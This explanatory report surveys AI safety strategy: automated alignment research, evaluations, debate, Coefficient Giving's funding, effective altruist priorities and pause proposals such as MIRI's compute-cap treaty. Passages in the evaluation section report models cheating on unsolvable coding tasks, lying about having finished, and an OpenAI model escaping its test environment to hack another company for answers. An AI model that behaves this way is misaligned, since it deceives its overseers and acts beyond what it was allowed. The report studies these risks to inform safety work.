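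Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on people being able to judge that work. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If a wrong answer looks right to the judges, training rewards it. One proposed remedy, recursive reward modelling, has AI assistants help people evaluate the answers. *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expresses doubt that this will keep working indefinitely.

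Researchers study how humans might supervise a superintelligence by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They measure the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could score 80%, the humans' method would bring the strong model to about 65% and the agents' method would bring it to about 79%.

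The agents' best method did less well outside the original task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, reports that it scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks, the latter still twice the human baseline. Anthropic, which had paid for the research, then tried the method on a production model, but the gain vanished, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026).

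### Testing models and proving theorems

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as hack into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Others measure whether it misbehaves.

The research group METR measures models' general capability by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Kokotajlo says models have since become too good for the benchmark, so it's hard to tell how fast they are improving. If models outgrow a dangerous-capability test, developers who rely on it likewise need a harder one before they can tell how much danger the next model adds.

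Testers can measure misbehaviour by giving a model a coding task that has no solution and checking whether it admits that it failed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results for models from earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts. These figures come from different companies' tests, so they don't show which model is more honest.

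Tests can be dangerous too, as Claude's break-ins showed. An OpenAI model also broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers.

An evaluation doesn't make a model safer unless someone acts on the result, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Repeating a test also weakens it. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes checking models with about half a dozen safeguards, called "bumpers", and correcting the models by trial and error. The post acknowledges that using the same tests many times favours models that can get past them. If a test misses a dangerous model 5% of the time, and a company retrains a model ten times but gets a dangerous version each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes.

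Theoretical alignment researchers look for guarantees that don't depend on testing every case. One idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges them. Researchers hope that pointing out a mistake is easier than hiding one. But a dishonest system could make an argument with a thousand steps and one subtle error. Its opponent might know the conclusion was false but be unable to find the error in a reasonable time.

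Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version of debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that small changes in those estimates don't change the answer. The theorem is about ideal players and doesn't give a success rate. Nobody knows whether training would produce such players, or how often the condition holds for questions that matter.

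### How research and restraint depend on each other

In his essay series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. To avoid disaster, the frontier has to stay within the range. This depends on three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It extends the range.
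- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. It shows where the range ends.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. It keeps developers from going beyond the range.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch that helps them see it, and they must be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. Scalable oversight is mainly like the lamp because it makes AI development safer, evaluations are mainly like the torch because they help developers see the risks, and interpretability can do both.

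Suppose it would take 24 months of research to make the next generation of AI safe, and companies will build it in nine. They would have to wait another 15 months for the research to finish. If better tools doubled the speed of research, it would take 12 months, and they would have to wait only three. Both the research and the delay depend on evaluation. Without evaluations that can reveal danger, companies have little reason to wait, and they can't tell when it's safe to continue.

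Carlsmith draws this conclusion himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). If some realistic futures require a slowdown for humanity to survive, he writes, refusing ever to slow down amounts to a plan to die in those futures. But he disagrees with campaigners who want the AI safety community to largely give up technical work and promote restraint instead. He thinks the extra time should go mainly to alignment research, especially because he doubts a global halt could last for decades.

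### Can AI do the alignment research?

When OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Transformer. By 2025 there were about six times as many. A few thousand people work on alignment more broadly, but that is still tiny compared with the rest of AI research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that the field has far more promising ideas than people to try them.

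In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries most about a future in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors while safety still depends on a few slow humans. He wants to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then use it to help align anything stronger. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could certainly build this more modest system first, and that with its help they might succeed where they would have failed alone.

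Some evidence already suggests that this can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

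Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. It took them 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans were paid $150. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

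All ten problems had benchmarks, which gave the agents a score to improve. Carlsmith expects much less success with conceptual research, where nobody can run an experiment or check a proof, so people have to judge for themselves whether an argument is right. He hopes automating the empirical work first will produce better ways to check the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain how this could go wrong even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Someone eventually has to combine hundreds of results into one judgement about whether the next system is safe. If people train the agents by rewarding work that looks good, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are worst at spotting. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about having only one try applies too, since people might discover such a mistake only after releasing a dangerous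 system.

The results may also share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and it passes five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about one in 28,000. If the tests all miss the same dangerous models, it falls only to about one in 46. Agents built from the same model are likely to miss the same problems, so the first estimate could be far too low.

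Human checking also limits how fast alignment research can go. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, a post on LessWrong, argues that skilled people would still have to verify the results, and guesses that AI is unlikely to speed up the research more than threefold. For example, if checking takes a third of the time the whole job used to take, research can go at most three times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Having AI do more of the checking would raise that limit, but people would then have to trust the AI's checks.

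Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI reject the plan. They argue in their book that an AI with human-level ability couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that one "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses" would be too dangerous to trust before someone had solved it. They would rather stop AI development, find ways to make people more intelligent, and have those people solve alignment. MIRI now puts more effort into governance and public communication than into alignment papers. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that the plan doesn't require a genius-level AI, only agents that people can trust with research tasks that would take a person a year.

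The AI Futures Project is less pessimistic about the method but thinks there won't be enough time. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. A misaligned system might also hide its misalignment until it was too late. He thinks a few months won't be enough, and that a decade probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as good as human experts and thinking a hundred times faster, would finish the work in a few years.

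Kokotajlo's team's plan is to have AI systems monitor one another while people attack the defences to find weaknesses, and then to train expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative. Those systems would research how to build stronger systems that people can understand or prove safe. The plan lets a pause continue for as long as this takes. Without a deal to pause, Kokotajlo expects the work to come too late.

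The results so far suggest that AI can help with safety research before it is smarter than every human. They show much less about whether it can solve the problems Yudkowsky and Soares care about, because nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would remain loyal once it could take over. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public test even for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Automated research is worth pursuing, but companies shouldn't set their release dates assuming it will succeed.

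### Does safety research speed up AI?

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that backfired. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, developed it in 2017, partly as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. Human raters preferred answers from an RLHF-trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out that November and set off a rush of investment. Critics argue that RLHF turned an awkward research tool into a product, and so brought dangerous AI closer.

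Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI was small, because others would have made the models useful before long. He also thought that holding the technique back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what the models could do and progress was more sudden when they found out. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on how long others would have taken. The technique had been public for five years before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that not everyone was quick to use it.

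The economics blogger Nicholas Decker goes further, writing in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026) that alignment research "is simply capabilities research" that patches particular bugs. He's right about some problems. Businesses want assistants that tell them the truth, so AI companies will pay to reduce flattery and errors anyway. But a model that behaved well only until it could seize power would sell just as well as a safe one, so companies have much less commercial reason to look for the difference.

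Donors and researchers who want to avoid hastening dangerous AI rely on the principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Under this principle, people should try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. For example, an alignment project helps if it brings a needed safety method forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by one, but it does harm if those figures are reversed.

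Automation makes the principle harder to apply. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment*, a post on LessWrong, points out that many tasks in alignment research, such as debugging code and finding good training data, are the same as in other machine learning research. An agent that can do one kind of research can mostly do the other, and companies decide how many copies work on each. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can check its results against objective measures such as revenue and try again after a failure.

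The principle favours work that commercial motives wouldn't lead companies to do, or not until much later. Theory is a good candidate, since a proof about debate does little to improve a company's next chatbot. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. The foundation is also helping Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

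## How are money and people divided, and should survival come first?

The $160 million grant to Resolution was nearly as large as the $168 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 to all its work on technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people). Annual commitments to that work rose to $351 million in 2025, and in 2026 the foundation was on track to pass $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone. Biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million when the foundation published its 2026 figures.

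The increase was larger than the foundation's leaders had expected. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations takes so much staff time. Berger had at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues believed, and for several years he half expected progress to slow.

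Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because its staff think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors. These may include Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Charities and research groups need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums well, so the foundation wants them to start growing now.

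Individual grants have become larger and quicker. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute twelve days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Moving this fast makes sense if only a few years are left, but it gives the foundation less time to notice that a project might accelerate dangerous AI as well as make AI safer.

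### Global health, animals and the AI companies

Funding for poverty charities hasn't fallen in absolute terms. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its planned 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. One of this year's grants pays $62.6 million for campaigns to distribute more than 16 million bednets in Nigeria, or under $4 a net.

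The foundation's 2026 figures for AI safety and for GiveWell are both about $1 billion, but they aren't quite comparable. By the end of November, only $373.4 million of the GiveWell money had become grants. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, also describes the extra global health giving as "a temporary surge", meant partly to prepare charities for other donors' money.

Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its grants for farm animals, but it has not published a total alongside the AI figures. Berger says its past work has improved the lives of over three billion animals, mostly by getting companies to promise better conditions. Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal programme, wrote in an August newsletter that new AI millionaires had given "tens of millions" to help factory-farmed animals this year, as quoted in Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant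 based future* (2026). Coefficient Giving has also promised to put a share of any future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments towards malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

All these sums are small compared with what companies spend on building and running AI. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in one financial year, more than 200 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Some of that money is for running existing models rather than training new ones, but the figure also covers only one company.

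AI safety is much less neglected than it was. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $1 per life saved dates from when the one major funder they knew of spent under $30 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone now commits over thirty times that. By 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, an extra dollar should now do about a thirtieth as much good. That would raise the cost to about $30 a life, still far below the $4,000 for bednets. But if the risk is a constant 20% per century, as Thorstad assumes, the original figure becomes $2,500, and the same adjustment raises it to $75,000, far more than bednets.

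Other changes bring the cost back down. Putting the risk from AI at 5%, instead of the 0.1% in the original estimate, divides both figures by fifty. Berger also thinks more capable models have made experimental safety research more tractable. Reid accepts that GiveWell's grants have diminishing returns too.

Coefficient Giving splits its budget between worldviews so that no single set of moral assumptions determines all its spending. It has also traditionally tried to balance its funds so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of them. A foundation that took the largest longtermist estimates literally would instead spend everything on reducing existential risk. Dividing the money is a sensible response to estimates that vary by a factor of a trillion, though there is no formula for how big each share should be.

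### Is there a shortage of people?

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement's main careers charity, announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It kept its older career advice online but stopped promoting AI as just one of several problems. Graduates who ask it how to do the most good are now much more likely to hear about AI than about malaria.

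Memos written for the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that AI safety is limited by talent, not funding. Coefficient Giving likewise says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its grants are limited mainly by its own staff time.

The AI safety field isn't short of willing beginners. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Experienced people who can start and run an organisation seem scarce. One summit attendee wanted much more effort to recruit them, and complained that most fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies.

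Money and talent aren't really separate constraints, because AI companies bid for the same people. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill says a technical safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year at some employers, counting equity. Berger says some people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and that the foundation won't match that pay. Instead, it is looking for company staff who would leave to start safety projects, and offering to fund them.

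This favours working over giving for people who have the rare skills. The fiftieth good applicant for a junior post adds little by applying, and may do more by earning and donating, or by working on a problem that hardly anyone else works on.

### What do effective altruists themselves want?

The movement's members are less focused on AI than its careers advice suggests. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the available resources each cause should get, and they could give several causes the top rating. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. About 70% put AI risk at or near the top, and about the same proportion did so for global health.

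When asked to divide the movement's resources themselves, respondents on average gave about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Some respondents gave everything to one of these three groups of causes, while others gave that same group nothing.

Highly engaged members favoured AI more. They would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged members would give 29.7% and 45.8%. This may be because people who spend time in the movement find its arguments about AI convincing, or because those who mainly care about poverty give to GiveWell's charities and see no reason to go to the conferences. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

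Global poverty was clearly the top cause when the survey began in 2015, and AI has risen steadily since. Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating rose while agreement with longtermism, the claim that the very long-term future matters most, fell slightly. Respondents were neutral about that claim on average, with one group agreeing and another disagreeing. People who accept it rate AI higher, but many others evidently support AI work because they expect trouble in their own lifetimes.

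Coefficient Giving doesn't take instructions from these members, but its 2025 spending was fairly close to what they wanted. It gave away more than $1 billion, of which $416 million, or at most about 40%, went to AI safety and biosecurity.

### Surviving and flourishing

Longtermists have mostly spent their share on preventing catastrophe. MacAskill thinks they should spend much more of it on making the future better if humanity survives. He makes this argument in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens a series from the research organisation Forethought. He and the economist Philip Trammell set out the mathematics in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025).

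Let S be the probability of getting through this century without extinction or anything else that makes the future nearly worthless. Let F be the expected value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then roughly

S × F

In MacAskill's illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the total to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise the total to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

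In general, the gain from perfecting the future divided by the gain from ensuring survival is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

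Greater optimism about survival makes the ratio larger, but it is still 27 with the summit attendees' median risk of 25% and F kept at 10%.

F is the number that matters most, and most people find a value of 10% strange. It means that a future can be far better than today's world and still lose nine tenths of what was possible. MacAskill thinks people picture utopia as their own society without its worst faults, and that the best use of a galaxy's resources might be as far beyond that as we can imagine. Future people might never work out what is good, or might know but prefer to spend the resources on themselves.

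In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi accept that, by common sense, a world of a hundred billion free and happy people already has a significant fraction of the best possible value. If survivors would probably reach a world like that, and it's worth 90% of the best, the ratio falls to 0.44 and survival matters more than twice as much. The result can therefore reverse depending on the answer to a question about value that nobody has a method for settling.

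The model also treats S and F as independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%. But someone who averts a catastrophe has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. Preventing catastrophes would then be about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the relationship could be the reverse for AI, since conditions that make a fast takeover likely might also make the best futures better.

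### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

Nobody can buy all of either gain, so the ratios are little help in deciding where the next dollar should go. If $1 billion removed 1% of all the risk in this example, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed for AI, S would rise from 80% to 80.2%. A rival project would match that by raising F from 10% to 10.025%. That increase is small, but it's hard to name a project that would achieve it or a test that would show whether it had.

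MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, and they expect it to stay that way, because most people don't want to die but hardly anyone would pay much for a better allocation of distant stars. The US government values a life at about $10 million. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by 0.1 percentage points.

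They acknowledge that this argument can also favor work on survival. If people already want to survive, campaigners only have to convince them that the danger is real. To improve the far future, campaigners may have to convince people to care about something new, perhaps against their own interests. One laboratory can invest in alignment, and one country can stockpile protective equipment, but legal rights for AI systems or rules for settling space would need regulation, often international. Work on improving the far future might also come too late if AGI is less than about three years away. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view and claims only that flourishing is in "the same ballpark" as survival.

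People who want to affect the very distant future also have good reason to start by preventing extinction, because it's the one event whose effects are clearly permanent. A law on the rights of digital minds passed in 2030, by contrast, could be gone by 2050.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two answers to this. One is that outcomes other than extinction could also be permanent, and MacAskill and Assadi think such an outcome is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. If settlers spread to other stars, the first division of territory might also last, because an attacker would have to cross light years and a defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. A dictator who expected to rule for only ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and then use AGI to stay in power permanently.

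All this is speculative, especially the part about stars. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the paper, adds that an AI system enforcing a constitution would keep learning about the world, which could gradually change how it interprets its goals.

The other answer is harder to get round. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably carry on building and might spread through space, so Earth would still have produced a lasting civilisation. Someone who thinks only the end of civilisation has lasting effects therefore has no longtermist reason to work on alignment. If they work on it anyway because it matters who controls the future, they should care about a permanent dictatorship too. (They can of course also care about not being killed, which needs no theory about the far future.)

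### When putting survival first goes wrong

MacAskill and Assadi mainly criticise Bostrom's maxipok rule, under which altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They imagine that terrorists could soon have weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to nothing, but it would permanently make civilisation 5% worse by reducing diversity and freedom. The expected value of the future would be 95% of its potential with the government and 99% without it, yet under maxipok altruists should still choose the government. That would be the better choice if the risk of extinction without the government were above 5%.

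The rule works if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because rival groups may divide the universe and use their parts very differently, so the total value could fall anywhere in between.

Commenters on *Against Maxipok* have good replies. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow something else, and one counterexample doesn't settle that. One commenter thinks most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would destroy over 90% of its value and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. Another points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

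These replies narrow the dispute considerably. Both sides can support work to stop a small group from using AI to seize permanent power, whether they count it as survival or flourishing. They still disagree about smaller improvements, such as making a tolerable world order slightly fairer before it becomes permanent. The case for putting survival ahead of these improvements seems stronger for now, because we can at least recognise an approaching catastrophe.

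In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill asks the movement to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. He would keep global health, factory farming, AI safety and biosecurity as causes, and add others such as the character and welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, coups that use AI and the governance of space. He suggests that about 15% of members should work mainly on non-traditional causes, rising to 30% or more. He admits that the new fields have few organisations to join, as AI risk did around 2014, so most people would have to do something else first and switch later.

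### What the summit attendees would fund

Some of the leading people in AI safety already lean this way. Before the February summit, the organisers asked whether those tackling existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of the 59 people whose answers they published, 43 wanted more resources to go to preventing AI-enabled human takeover, meaning a person or small group using obedient AI to seize lasting power. The average answer was +0.78, compared with +0.51 for work on better futures.

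Misaligned AI takeover, the concern that gave rise to the field, scored −0.14. The respondents who lowered the score mostly expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research when asked to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of fourteen. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

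The question was about changes from current spending, so the result doesn't show that respondents think misalignment no longer matters. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times the resources that work on preventing human power grabs does, and someone can think misalignment is the bigger danger and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere. The wording was also loose enough that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, while others felt free to ask for more of everything.

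The reading list may also have influenced them. One critic objected that prominent members of the community had written widely read memos promoting human takeover as a priority, and that the organisers had shown these to attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading any.

There are substantive reasons for the shift, though. Current models understand what people want far better than many researchers expected ten years ago, so wholly alien goals seem less likely. AI has also advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to see the value of controlling it, but perhaps too fast for governments to stop them. Alignment doesn't prevent this and could make it easier, since a dictator needs AI that obeys.

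One attendee would have given "much more" to an AI slowdown, pause or moratorium if the survey had included that category. They conceded that this would be hard to achieve, but thought every plan for going ahead at full speed was too fragile to rely on.

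## What kinds of pause and slowdown have been proposed?

By 2022, AI safety researchers had spent well over a decade trying to design safe AI, but most had dismissed the idea of stopping or delaying dangerous AI. Since then, people inside and outside the field have proposed measures ranging from a two-week wait between models to a worldwide ban that could last decades.

### Why the field was reluctant

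Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI down. Many feared that a slowdown would mostly affect careful American companies, so reckless or foreign ones would build dangerous AI first. Global coordination seemed hopeless. Researchers at the AI companies were friends and useful allies who might resent a campaign against their work. Some people thought safety research did most good just before dangerous AI arrived, which would make an early delay nearly worthless. Grace suspected other motives, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, or not wanting to look like a Luddite.

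Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought her colleagues were applying a double standard. They were willing to try to build a superintelligence that would never harm anyone, but thought it too ambitious to persuade people not to build a harmful one. She also argued that restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Scientists have barely pursued human cloning in any country, even without an explicit agreement between governments. (Few of her examples had as much money behind them as AI does now.)

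AI development could also slow down without a treaty if funders moved their money to other research, journals published fewer useful details, or governments limited the supply of chips. Grace had no strong view on whether to try any of these, but she thought the initial answer should be "probably" and that people in the field were saying "of course not" without much thought.

Slowing AI became a much more common goal in the field around this time. ChatGPT had come out three weeks before Grace's essay, so it's hard to tell how much her arguments contributed.

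### Open letters and protests

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, whose other requests included independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities and public money for safety research.

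Two of the institute's founders, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, have long worked on or funded efforts to reduce existential risk. Most of the other famous signatories had no particular connection with effective altruism. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company the same year, also signed.

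OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates didn't think asking one group to pause would solve anything. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He argued in *Time* that alignment might take decades and that the halt should be indefinite.

No company paused. AI companies instead invested heavily in larger systems, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter did help get governments' attention, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023.

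Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants a slowdown but still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says nobody could explain what to do with the extra time. He argues that models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to a pause for setting up audits and regulators, which takes time whatever the models can do.

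The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma became worried about AI after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members have demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and OpenAI's headquarters, and in thirteen countries before a 2024 summit in Seoul. They want an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under their proposal, developers could train powerful general systems only if they could guarantee safety, and release them only if the systems had no dangerous capabilities. Meindertsma cites the treaties that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals and banned blinding laser weapons as precedents.

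PauseAI calls its proposed pause temporary, but the pause has no fixed length. If the condition for ending it is read literally as a guarantee of safety, the pause could be permanent, because hardly any technology comes with such a guarantee.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. People with such different views could agree on it partly because it was brief and didn't specify which systems the ban would cover, who would enforce it or how.

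### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and researchers on MIRI's technical governance team have described what one could involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

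Scher and colleagues start with the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which researchers count in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Their rules have two thresholds:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² operations is unrestricted.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

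Inspectors can't enforce a training limit unless they know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

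The limit is 16 because a hidden cluster that small would take years to break the ban. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed for a common kind of training, 16 of them would need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. They could still easily break the monitoring rule, since they would reach its threshold of 10²² in about two weeks.

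At first, inspectors would need physical access to the monitored chips to check whether people were using them to run old models or train new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later do some of this checking.

The most contentious part is a ban on research into better ways of training general AI. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress.

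Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitored. Research on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and perhaps sanctions. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

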